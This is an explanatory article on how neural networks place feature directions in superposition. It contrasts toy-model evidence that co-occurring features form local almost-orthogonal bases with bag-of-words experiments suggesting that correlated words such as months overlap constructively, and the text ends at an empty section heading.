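# Local, almost-orthogonal bases: how neural networks represent features that occur together

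## Features, directions and overlap

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. When a network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, each layer produces a list of m numbers called the hidden activation, which one can picture as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Many researchers suppose that this arrow is a sum of simpler arrows, each representing a recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a dog. Trained networks appear to represent more of these properties than they have dimensions, so some of the arrows must overlap, meaning that they are not at right angles to each other. Researchers disagree about which arrows overlap, and in particular about whether properties that often occur together have arrows at right angles or at smaller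 angles.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, with a value that is zero when the property is absent. This definition leaves open which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three answers: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. In small artificial models, the question does not arise because the experimenter chooses the features.

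Each feature i has a feature direction w_i, a vector of m numbers. A feature that is present with value x_i adds x_i times w_i to the activation. With d features in all, the activation is

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_d w_d = Σ x_i w_i,

or h = Wx for short, where the matrix W has the feature directions as its columns. The features themselves may depend on the input in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, is a plain weighted sum.

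This picture is a hypothesis about trained networks, and at best an approximation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to quantities in language models that vary along curved surfaces and to concepts that each take up several dimensions. Neither fits the rule of one direction per feature.

To read a feature back out, a later layer can take the inner product of h with w_i, that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result splits into two parts:

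⟨w_i, h⟩ = ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ x_j.

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum that follows is the interference, which is the contribution of all the other active features. If w_i has length one and is orthogonal to every other direction, the interference is zero and the readout is exactly x_i.

### How many directions fit

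At most m directions can be mutually orthogonal in m dimensions, because nonzero orthogonal vectors are linearly independent and an m-dimensional space contains at most m linearly independent vectors. The orthogonal vectors are independent because, if a weighted sum of them is zero, taking the inner product of that sum with any one of the vectors shows that the vector's weight is zero.

Far more directions fit in a space if they only need to be almost orthogonal. If we pick two vectors of length one at random and rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of its m coordinates add up to one and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√m. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) use this argument in *Mathematics of Data Science* to conclude that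 two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always almost orthogonal. For m = 768, the width of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, the typical cosine is about 0.036, which puts the angle about two degrees away from a right angle. Roughly one random pair in two hundred has a cosine above 0.1 in size. Elhage and colleagues note that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

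Small overlaps add up. If k other features are active, each with value 1 and a random direction in m dimensions, the interference on a readout is typically about √(k/m). In 768 dimensions, that is 0.11 for ten active features and 0.36 for a hundred. Adding extra directions therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

### Superposition and the overlap matrix

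In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must be able to recover the feature values to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, one could choose any number of directions in a layer and claim that the layer represents them all.

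A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition, although superposition was proposed to explain such neurons. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along the two axes of a plane, one neuron each, and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Interference depends on the inner products between directions, which rotation doesn't change.

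The overlap matrix WᵀW contains the inner products of the feature directions, with one row and one column per feature. The diagonal entry for feature i is ‖w_i‖², the squared length of its direction, which is about 1 if the layer represents the feature fully and 0 if it drops the feature. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is ⟨w_i, w_j⟩, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions when both have length one. If this entry is zero, neither feature affects the other's readout. When feature j is active, a positive entry raises the readout of feature i and a negative entry lowers it. If a layer gave every feature its own dimension, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

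When there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be orthogonal. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squares of the off-diagonal entries in the matrix of dot products add up to at least d(d − m)/m. The diagonal entries sum to d, so the eigenvalues do too, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least d²/m. This sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix, and subtracting the d ones on the diagonal gives the bound. The bound sets a minimum for the total squared overlap but doesn't determine which pairs of features overlap.

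### The toy autoencoder

To see where a trained model puts its overlap, one needs a model whose features are known in advance. Elhage and colleagues built one by generating the features themselves. Each input x is a list of d feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability, and otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into m numbers, fewer than d, and tries to rebuild it:

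x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here W maps the features down to the hidden activation, Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction, and b adds one constant, the bias, to each readout. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²,

where the weight I_i sets how important feature i is. Because the same W serves for writing and for reading, the overlap matrix is the whole of the model apart from the bias and the ReLU. Layers of real networks need not be tied together in this way.

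The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile in this model. Two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, form an antipodal pair. If only the first is active, with value 0.7, the raw readouts are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns them into 0.7 and 0, which are both correct. If both are active with value 0.7, they cancel, and the model reads both as absent. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present independently with probability p, the pair has an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for a layer that stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other as zero. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

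To cancel positive overlap, a model needs the bias as well. Suppose an absent feature overlaps by 0.2 with a feature active at 1. The absent feature's readout would be 0.2, and a bias of −0.2 brings it back to zero. The same bias also subtracts 0.2 from the readout when the feature is present, so trained models compensate with somewhat longer directions.

Both devices reduce interference in the readouts of absent features. They do little for a feature that is present, because its readout is positive and the ReLU passes it on with the interference included. So it matters a great deal which features are active at the same time.

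### Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first m of these directions gives the m-dimensional linear summary with the smallest squared error. The toy autoencoder also learns PCA if its ReLU is removed. Prieto and colleagues recall from older work that the best WᵀW is then the projection onto the m leading components. PCA always returns orthogonal directions, and never more of them than there are dimensions, so running it on a network's activations can recover the true feature directions only if they are orthogonal.

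A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the opposite assumption. It is a separate model that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than m, and rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a decoder direction and its own activation, which the SAE computes from h and uses as the direction's weight in the sum. Training lowers the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active latents small. The decoder directions need not be orthogonal, and a latent need not match a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that split one feature over several latents, and note that two dictionaries can explain the same activations, so accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to choose between them.

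### Two meanings of "correlated"

A correlated feature set is a group of features that tend to occur together. For example, fur, ears and eyes often appear in the same photographs, and windows and doors in others. In the 2022 toy models, the features in a set are either all active or all zero on any input.

Value correlation is the degree to which the sizes of two features vary together on inputs where both are present. The apparent sizes of an animal's left and right eyes both increase as the animal comes closer to the camera, while the length of its fur may have nothing to do with either. Elhage and colleagues made the features in a set appear together but drew their values independently, so their sets have complete co-occurrence and no value correlation.

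The ordinary correlation coefficient mixes co-occurrence with correlation between the features' values when both are active. For a pair from such a set, active on a fraction p of inputs with independent values between 0 and 1, the coefficient is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), or about 0.74 when p = 0.05. Once both features are present, the value of one gives no information about the value of the other, so a reader who saw only the coefficient might overestimate how far one feature determines the other. The distinction also matters when comparing studies, because Prieto and colleagues train on records of which words occur in a stretch of text. Every value in those records is 0 or 1, so co-occurrence is the only possible correlation.

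### The claim

From their experiments with correlated feature sets, Elhage and colleagues concluded that such a set tends to form a local almost-orthogonal basis. In terms of the overlap matrix: for a correlated set S, the block of WᵀW that belongs to S is nearly diagonal,

⟨w_i, w_j⟩ ≈ 0 for all i ≠ j in S,

while the layer as a whole is in superposition. With more features than dimensions the whole matrix cannot be exactly diagonal, though in a wide layer every one of its off-diagonal entries can be small. The claim is therefore about where the overlap falls: mainly between features of different sets, and hardly at all within one. If the same were true of real networks, one could assume that on a suitably restricted set of inputs the active features do not overlap. This local non-superposition assumption would make PCA a sound tool on those inputs.

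The claim does not quantify "nearly", which matters in a wide layer because even random directions there are almost orthogonal. In 768 dimensions, their cosines are about 0.036, so small cosines within a set are weak evidence on their own. To support the claim, a study has to show that co-occurring features overlap less than unrelated features do.

Four features in a plane show the arrangement at its plainest. Let set A have the directions e1 and e2, the two axes, and let set B have −e1 and −e2. The overlap matrix is:

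| | A: e1 | A: e2 | B: −e1 | B: −e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: e1** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **A: e2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B: −e1** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B: −e2** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The blocks for A and for B are diagonal, so all of the overlap is between the sets. The squared off-diagonal entries add up to 4, the minimum for four directions in two dimensions. If set A is active with values 0.8 and 0.3, the activation is (0.8, 0.3) and the four raw readouts are 0.8, 0.3, −0.8 and −0.3. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which gives the correct value for every feature.

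A second arrangement uses the same four directions but assigns e1 and −e1 to set A, and e2 and −e2 to set B. The total overlap is still 4. The same input now produces the activation (0.5, 0), and the model reads A's features as 0.5 and 0. It makes this kind of error whenever either set appears. If each set appears independently on 5 per cent of inputs, the second arrangement causes errors on nearly 10 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.25 per cent for the first, which causes errors only when both sets appear together.

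In this view, which Elhage and colleagues drew from their toy models, co-occurring features have separate directions. Prieto and colleagues find instead that co-occurring features often share directions, with positive overlap, so the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other.

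## The case for keeping co-occurring features orthogonal

The view that co-occurring features have orthogonal directions comes from one part of *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues moved from independent features to correlated ones. They wanted to know whether researchers could identify neurons that respond to several unrelated features by retraining the network and checking whether the same features share a neuron again. This check works only if chance decides which features share a neuron, because the statistics of the data would produce much the same groups every time. The experiments suggested that the statistics decide, since features that occur together ended up at right angles and features that exclude each other ended up in opposite directions.

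### Four features in a plane

The smallest experiment has two correlated sets of two features and a hidden layer with two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained several models in this setup and plotted each model's four feature directions in the plane, rotating and flipping the plots to a common orientation. The two features in each set are at right angles, and each points directly opposite a feature in the other set.

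The companion experiment used the same model but trained it on anticorrelated sets of features, in which at most one feature is active at a time. With some probability every feature in a set is zero, and otherwise one feature, chosen at random, takes a value between 0 and 1. When there were two sets of two features, the model represented the two features in each set in opposite directions.

Both experiments produce the same square of directions, but with the features arranged differently on its corners. Four features can form two opposite pairs in three ways. Two of these ways put the members of each set in different pairs, so random pairing would produce the result for correlated features in two models out of three, and a single run would be weak evidence. The result for anticorrelated features is harder to get by chance, since random pairing would produce it in one model out of three, or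 in four models in a row one time in 81.

A later toy model had the same outcome with common features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the features within a set are mutually exclusive and each occurs in about half of the samples, and the two-dimensional model still stores them as antipodal pairs. Superposition normally depends on sparse features, but only because sparsity makes it unlikely that two features are active at once, so two features that never occur together can share an axis however common they are.

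### What separation saves

A short calculation gives the size of the advantage. Suppose that each of two correlated pairs of features is active with probability p, independently of the other pair, that all values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the biases are zero. The pairs are "separated" if the two members of each pair lie on different axes, each opposite a member of the other pair, and "opposed" if they lie opposite each other on one axis.

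Take one axis that holds two features in opposite directions, both active, with values u and v. The hidden activation on that axis is u − v, and the two readouts are ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(v − u). If u is the larger value, the readouts are u − v and 0, where the correct answers are u and v, so both are wrong by v. If v is larger, both are wrong by u. The squared error on the axis is therefore twice the square of the smaller value:

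error = 2 · min(u, v)².

The smaller value exceeds t only if both values do, which has probability (1 − t)². Its density is therefore 2(1 − t), and the average of its square is

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 2/4 = 1/6.

The average loss on an axis is therefore 1/3 when both of its features are active. It is zero when only one is active, because the ReLU sets the other feature's readout to zero.

With separated pairs, both features on an axis are active only when both pairs are active, which happens with probability p². There are two axes, so the expected loss is 2 · p² · 1/3 = 2p²/3. With opposed pairs, both features on an axis are active whenever their pair is active, which happens with probability p, so the expected loss is 2 · p · 1/3 = 2p/3. This is 1/p times the expected loss with separated pairs, or 20 times at p = 0.05.

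The same method gives the loss for independent features and for anticorrelated sets. In the table, each independent feature and each set is active with probability p, so each member of an anticorrelated set is active with probability p/2. The figures in brackets are for p = 0.05.

| Data | Members of a set on different axes | Members of a set opposite each other |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated sets | 2p²/3 (0.0017) | 2p/3 (0.033) |
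| Independent features | 2p²/3 (0.0017) | 2p²/3 (0.0017) |
| Anticorrelated sets | p²/6 (0.0004) | 0 |

When features are independent, it doesn't matter which ones share an axis. When they start to occur together, the loss rises twentyfold for opposed pairs but doesn't change for separated pairs. Opposed pairs are then no better than leaving out one feature from each pair. A model that stored one member of each pair perfectly and always output zero for the other would also have a loss of 2p/3, because the average squared value of an active feature is 1/3.

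For independent features, Elhage and colleagues give a more general argument that groups inputs by how many features are active. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one, and on those inputs negative overlap adds no loss. When features come in correlated sets, no input has exactly one active feature, but the argument still works if we count active sets instead. Most inputs that contain any active set contain just one, so negative overlap adds almost no loss between features in different sets but a lot between features in the same set.

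The calculation compares only two arrangements, but a model can also place co-occurring features side by side or merge them into one direction, which Elhage and colleagues also observed when space was short.

### Six features in three dimensions

When a model with three hidden dimensions is trained on two sets of three correlated features, the six features end up at the corners of an octahedron. The corners lie in opposite pairs on three perpendicular axes, and each pair contains one feature from each set. Each set therefore has one feature on every axis and forms an orthogonal basis of the whole space.

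Six features can form three opposite pairs in 15 ways, and six of these pair every feature with one from the other set. Each of the other nine has one opposite pair inside each set and one pair across them. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, the octahedron has an expected loss of p² when all pairs are across the sets and 2p/3 + p²/3 otherwise. At p = 0.05 these are 0.0025 and 0.034, so the expected loss differs by a factor of about 14 between octahedra of the same shape, depending on which features are paired.

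Elhage and colleagues followed this model through training and found that its loss fell in distinct stages, each matching a simple change in the geometry. An early stage resembled PCA, and the directions later split apart into a better, nonlinear solution. They connect the early stage to a previous finding that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation first. The data also make this order plausible, because for small p the direction in which all three features of a set rise together has about ten times the variance of any direction that contrasts them. A model that starts with the largest sources of variance will therefore represent how active each set is before it represents the values of the individual members.

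Runs followed different paths. Some went directly into an antiprism (two parallel triangles, one twisted against the other), and some arranged the features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the path depends on which shape the model is closest to when an earlier stage ends. They describe the octahedron as apparently a strong attractor, meaning that training tends to end there from a range of starting points. The orthogonal arrangement thus appears late in training, after a period in which co-occurring features overlap heavily, so a model whose training stopped early might not have it.

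### Twenty features in ten dimensions

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "local almost-orthogonal basis" to describe a larger model with ten hidden dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features. They found that each set formed its own orthogonal basis, although the layer held twice as many features as it had dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* supports this with a picture of WᵀW as a grid of coloured squares, without giving numbers for its entries. The caption describes the features as orthogonal, while the main text describes them as "(nearly) orthogonal". The paper doesn't report an average overlap, a largest overlap or a comparison with random directions. The picture supports the general pattern, but readers can't tell from it whether a typical overlap inside a set is, say, 0.01 or 0.05.

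If we suppose that the pattern is exact, a good deal follows about the overlap between the sets. Let A be the 10 × 10 matrix whose columns are the directions of the first set, and B the same for the second. Each set is orthonormal, so AᵀA = I and BᵀB = I, where I is the identity matrix. Because A is square, AAᵀ = I as well. The overlaps between the sets are the entries of C = AᵀB, and

CᵀC = BᵀAAᵀB = BᵀB = I,

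so C is an orthogonal matrix. The full overlap matrix is

WᵀW = [ I  C ; Cᵀ  I ].

Each feature's squared overlaps with the ten features of the other set add up to 1, because every row and column of an orthogonal matrix has length one. Geometrically, the first set already spans all ten dimensions, so each direction in the second set is a combination of directions from the first.

If the two sets have values a and b, the raw readouts of the first set are a + Cb and those of the second are b + Cᵀa. When the second set is absent, b is zero and the first set's readouts equal a. Errors on active features therefore occur only on inputs where both sets appear.

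The algebra doesn't determine how a feature's overlap is divided among the features in the other set. At one extreme, a feature has one antipodal partner, with overlap −1, and is orthogonal to the other nine. At the other, its overlap with each of the ten has a magnitude of about 0.32, since ten times 0.32² is about 1. Elhage and colleagues don't say which of these their model learned.

With zero biases, all the absent features stay at exactly zero only if the features form antipodal pairs. When the first set is active with arbitrary values, a feature of the second set is sure to have an output of zero only if its column of C has no positive entries. Two such columns are orthogonal only if they are never both nonzero in the same row, because the products of their entries are never negative and so cannot cancel. The ten columns must therefore divide ten rows among them, so each has a single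 nonzero entry, −1.

The advantage of antipodal partners over a spread-out arrangement can be small, though. Suppose the overlaps are spread out but every column of C adds up to −1. When the first set is active, each absent feature's raw readout then averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, the same as with an antipodal partner. But a sum of ten terms has a longer tail, and about 4 per cent of the readouts rise above zero. On a normal approximation, the resulting squared error averages about 0.001 per absent feature. At p = 0.05, this raises the expected loss of the whole model by roughly an eighth, compared with a factor of 20 for the arrangement within the sets. So the loss gives a strong reason for orthogonality within each set and a much weaker one for exact antipodal partners across sets.

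### Overlap moves but does not disappear

Two orthogonal bases have the same total squared overlap as many arrangements that work far worse. The lower bound on this total is a standard result in frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that span a space with some redundancy. Datta and Oldroyd (2018), in *Low coherence unit norm tight frames*, state that only tight frames reach the bound, and *Frame potentials and the geometry of frames* (2014) credits Benedetto and Fickus with showing that tight frames do reach it. A tight frame covers every dimension equally, which means that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity.

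For 20 directions in 10 dimensions, the lower bound d(d − m)/m on total squared overlap is 20. Two orthogonal bases reach this minimum because WWᵀ = AAᵀ + BBᵀ = 2I, which makes them a tight frame. Each of the 20 features has squared overlaps that sum to 1 with the other basis and 0 with its own, so a direct count also gives 20.

Elhage and colleagues use a related measure, the dimensionality of a feature. It is the feature's squared length divided by the sum of the squared overlaps that all features, itself included, have with its unit direction. In the two-bases arrangement, this is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for every feature, and the 20 values add up to the ten available dimensions. Counting only the features in one set, each has dimensionality 1, as if there were no superposition.

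Other arrangements have the same total overlap of 20. One can split each set into five antipodal pairs, which at p = 0.05 produces 20 times as much interference, just as in the plane. Or one can try to spread the overlap evenly over all pairs of features. Datta and Oldroyd quote the Welch bound, according to which the largest overlap among d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), or 0.23 for 20 vectors in 10 dimensions. Every pair would have to overlap by exactly that amount to reach it. They note that such arrangements don't exist for many combinations of d and m, but an even spread is still a useful comparison.

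If overlap is spread evenly across all pairs of features, each active feature overlaps by 0.23 with each of the nine others that are always active with it. If the signs are random, the typical interference on its readout is about 0.4, while the value being read averages 0.5. With two orthogonal bases, this interference occurs only when both sets are active at once. The total overlap is 20 in both arrangements, but two bases reduce interference by moving the overlap to pairs of features that are rarely active together.

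### How far the arrangement can extend

If a correlated set has more features than the layer has dimensions, the features cannot all be orthogonal to each other, and the bound on total overlap applies within the set. For example, fifteen co-occurring features in ten dimensions have squared overlaps totaling at least 7.5, or an average of at least 0.5 per feature, no matter how training arranges them.

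The total number of features is also limited, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlap with one another. The three experiments in which correlated sets became orthogonal are exactly at both limits. Each had two sets of m features, giving four features in two dimensions, six in three and twenty in ten. The arrangement suits these cases because the second set can use the opposite ends of the first set's axes. When Elhage and colleagues put three correlated pairs into two dimensions, the members of a pair no longer ended up at right angles.

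Real layers differ from these models in both respects. They probably represent many more than twice as many features as they have dimensions, and a group of features that occur together is probably much smaller than the layer is wide. Because the groups are small, making the features within them orthogonal barely increases the overlap between other features. Suppose a layer of 768 dimensions holds 10,000 features in groups of ten. Only 0.09 per cent of all pairs fall inside a group, so making these pairs orthogonal would raise the minimum average squared overlap of the remaining pairs by only 0.09 per cent. At the minimum total overlap, a typical pair in this layer overlaps by 0.035, and the nine companions of an active feature together disturb its readout by about 0.06. Orthogonal groups would remove this disturbance, but it is small, so the pressure to remove it is far weaker than in a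 model with ten dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the geometry of their toy models seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to those models. They also said they were far from a full theory of superposition among unequal or correlated features.

Prieto and colleagues later confirmed part of the 2022 account, though they consider it incomplete for realistic data. They trained a toy autoencoder on 12 features whose correlations follow a circle, like those of the months of the year. With a ReLU and six to ten hidden dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in antipodal pairs. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form such pairs.

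Prieto and colleagues object that in the correlated pairs Elhage and colleagues used in their 2022 experiments, every principal component carries significant variance. This is because the values were drawn independently. In a set of ten features active on 5 per cent of inputs, 23 per cent of the variance lies in the differences between the features, divided equally among nine directions. A model that stored the set in fewer than ten dimensions would lose some of those differences, so each feature needs its own direction. In the text data that Prieto and colleagues study, a small number of components captures much of the variance, so the case for giving every co-occurring feature its own direction is weaker.

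## The case for letting co-occurring features overlap

In trained language models, directions for the days of the week lie on a circle, and directions for related subjects lie in clusters. Both patterns are hard to explain if networks keep co-occurring features apart. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites both patterns and argues that superposition alone doesn't explain where feature directions lie. Prieto and colleagues propose an explanation that keeps superposition, in which training puts correlated features close together because the overlap is useful.

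### Text as a bag of words

To test this idea, Prieto and colleagues needed features with realistic correlations and known values, so they used words. Their main corpus was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into records, each a line or a paragraph. They dropped common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive records and assigns each word a 1 if it appears anywhere in them and a 0 if it doesn't. The resulting list of 10,000 values is called a bag of words because it ignores word order and repetition.

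They used these lists to train the same ReLU autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, with hidden layers of several sizes, including 200, 800 and 1,000 dimensions. The training set had 1,621,198 samples and the validation set had 180,133.

These samples probably overlap a great deal. Hugging Face's *WikiText* page lists 1,801,350 rows in the training part of the corpus, and the two groups of samples add up to 19 fewer. Moving a 20-row window forward one row at a time would produce exactly that many samples, and neighbouring samples would share 19 of their 20 rows. If Prieto and colleagues split these samples at random, nearly every validation sample would have a close copy in the training data, and the validation scores would overstate how well the models handle new text.

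### How interference can help

Suppose a layer has only one dimension for the words "December" and "Christmas". Out of 100 samples, four contain both words, one contains just one of them, and 95 contain neither. Let both words have the direction 0.71, so that each squared length is 0.5 and the inner product is also 0.5. When both words are present, each readout is

0.5 (signal) + 0.5 (interference) = 1,

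which is correct. When only "December" is present, both readouts are 0.5, for a squared error of 0.5. The total error over the 100 samples is therefore 0.5. If the words had opposite directions, with lengths of one and a ReLU, they would cancel in the four samples that contain both, for a total error of 8. Storing one word and dropping the other would give an error of 4 or 5.

The shared direction works well because the two words are correlated. If each word were as frequent as it is now but occurred independently of the other, the shared direction would have a total error of about 4.3, compared with 0.4 for opposite directions.

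Prieto and colleagues give the general argument for any number of features. If q_i is the interference on feature i, the readout without bias or ReLU is

x'_i = ‖w_i‖² x_i + q_i.

Take a linear autoencoder, whose best WᵀW is the PCA projection, and suppose that all the data lie in the subspace that the m leading components span. Projecting a point onto a subspace that already contains it leaves the point unchanged, so x'_i = x_i for every feature, and

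q_i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i.

The interference is now proportional to the feature's own value. When the feature is present, the interference supplies the part of the readout that the signal lacks. When the feature is absent, the contributions of the other features cancel to zero. (If the features have nonzero averages, the bias absorbs them, and the same argument applies to deviations from the average.)

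Interference from other features can supply most of a feature's readout. In such a projection, the squared lengths of the d feature directions add up to m, the number of dimensions, so they average m/d. If 12 features share two dimensions equally, each squared length is 1/6, and the other 11 features supply the remaining five-sixths of the readout. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors such short directions.

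Real text lies only near a low-dimensional subspace, so there is a reconstruction error, ε_i = x_i − x'_i. The interference is then

q_i = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i − ε_i.

This equation is only a rearrangement of the readout equation, and it holds for any choice of directions. The claim that interference helps therefore depends on ε_i being small. For a linear autoencoder at its optimum, the expected squared errors add up to the variance in the components that the layer leaves out. Interference therefore becomes more useful as more of the data's variance is concentrated in a few components.

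### Suppressing false positives

If "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", a passage about December that never mentions Christmas could produce a false positive. The trained models use the ReLU and a negative bias to prevent this. In the following example, "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.8 and a bias of −0.6, and related words contribute 0.6:

| Passage | Signal | Interference | Bias | Output after ReLU |
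|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas" alone | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Christmas" with related words | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Related words without "Christmas" | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The related words raise the readout to the threshold, and the word itself raises it further. Adding the word to an otherwise unchanged passage can raise the output by at most ‖w_i‖². If w_i is very short, the network therefore can't both reconstruct the word accurately in context and avoid false positives.

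Prieto and colleagues observed this pattern in a trained model. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the model's output for it was 0.2, but related words such as "December" and "Day" brought that output closer to 1. In 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", the model reconstructed the word better than when it appeared alone. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and the bias suppressed the output for it.

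They found the same percentage for "Beatles". They scored reconstructions with R², the share of a feature's variance that the reconstruction accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² above 0.5 on validation samples but close to zero when each word appeared alone. The word "mbar", a unit of air pressure, was an extreme case. Other words from weather reports, such as "barometric" and "inHg", improved its reconstruction in every validation sample that contained it, and the model couldn't reconstruct it in unusual contexts.

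Comparing a word in context with the same word alone probably exaggerates the benefit of related words. Every training sample covers 20 records, so training sets the model's biases for inputs that contain many words. A single word might have a low output because the usual other words are missing. Comparing the same word in related and unrelated passages would separate the effect of related words from the effect of having other words at all. The case for constructive interference is stronger where Prieto and colleagues identify the words that help, because those words are related in meaning to the target.

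In cases like "mbar", the model infers that a word is present partly from the words that tend to occur with it. This lowers the average error, which is all that training optimizes, but it is less reliable than a record of the word itself.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify features in superposition by the kind of decoder that can recover them. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, recovers it with R² above a chosen threshold. It is in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders reach that threshold.

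If two equally frequent features share a single direction, the best linear decoder recovers each with R² = (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is their correlation coefficient. For "December" and "Christmas" in the example above, ρ is 0.88 and R² is 0.94. By contrast, a rare, independent antipodal pair is in non-linear superposition at any R² threshold between 0.5 and nearly 1, because decoding the features that accurately requires the ReLU.

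Using a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that a model with 800 hidden dimensions represented the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words passed neither test, so the model presumably recovered less than half of their variance.

These counts are weaker evidence for constructive interference than they may appear. The model had more dimensions than it had words in linear superposition, so each of those words could have had a dimension almost to itself, and a linear decoder would then recover it without help from other words. Such words would still count as being in superposition, because the definition requires only that a feature's direction have a nonzero inner product with one other direction, however small. About 89 per cent of the recovered words needed a non-linear decoder. Some of these may still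 benefit from related words, since the two mechanisms can act on the same feature, but the counts don't measure how many.

### Months in a circle

The names of the months provide clearer evidence because their correlations have a distinctive shape. In WikiText-103, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the values for the 12 months in the data, and the first two components arranged the months in a circle. They also found a circle when they applied PCA to the 12 feature directions in a ReLU model with 1,000 hidden dimensions.

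The circle follows from the correlations. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The 12 × 12 correlation matrix then has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time, and its principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. If the correlation falls smoothly with distance, the strongest pair of waves completes one cycle per year. Month k then has the coordinates

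(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12)),

which lie on a circle in calendar order.

Other researchers found the same shape with different methods. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports a circle of months from co-occurrence counts in text8, another corpus from Wikipedia. The first two components had strengths of 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two, which form waves with two cycles per year, had strengths of 0.88 and 0.76. The symmetry is only approximate, since a perfectly regular calendar would give equal strengths within each pair. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that the circle can survive without co-occurrence counts between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the time of year to recover it.

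When words are arranged in a circle, related words can raise each other's readouts without causing many false positives. In the bag-of-words model, "Christmas" points towards the months it occurs with, so "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to that readout nearly cancel, because vectors spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero.

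Prieto and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the months, and it reached an R² of 0.98. No two months were orthogonal, so by the paper's definition the months are in linear superposition. The lack of exact orthogonality is weak evidence, since random directions aren't exactly orthogonal either. The calendar order around the circle is much harder to explain by chance, because twelve points can go around a circle in about 20 million orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. But a plot of two components doesn't show how large the overlaps are, so it can't rule out that the months are nearly orthogonal in the other dimensions.

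A network can also arrange features in a circle when they are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. No two numbers were correlated in the data, but the network arranged them in circles because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy stayed at 94 per cent when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that held these values, and fell to 3 per cent when they removed that part. A circle is therefore evidence of constructive interference only if it matches the pattern of co-occurrence in the data, as the circle of months does.

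### Clusters of related words

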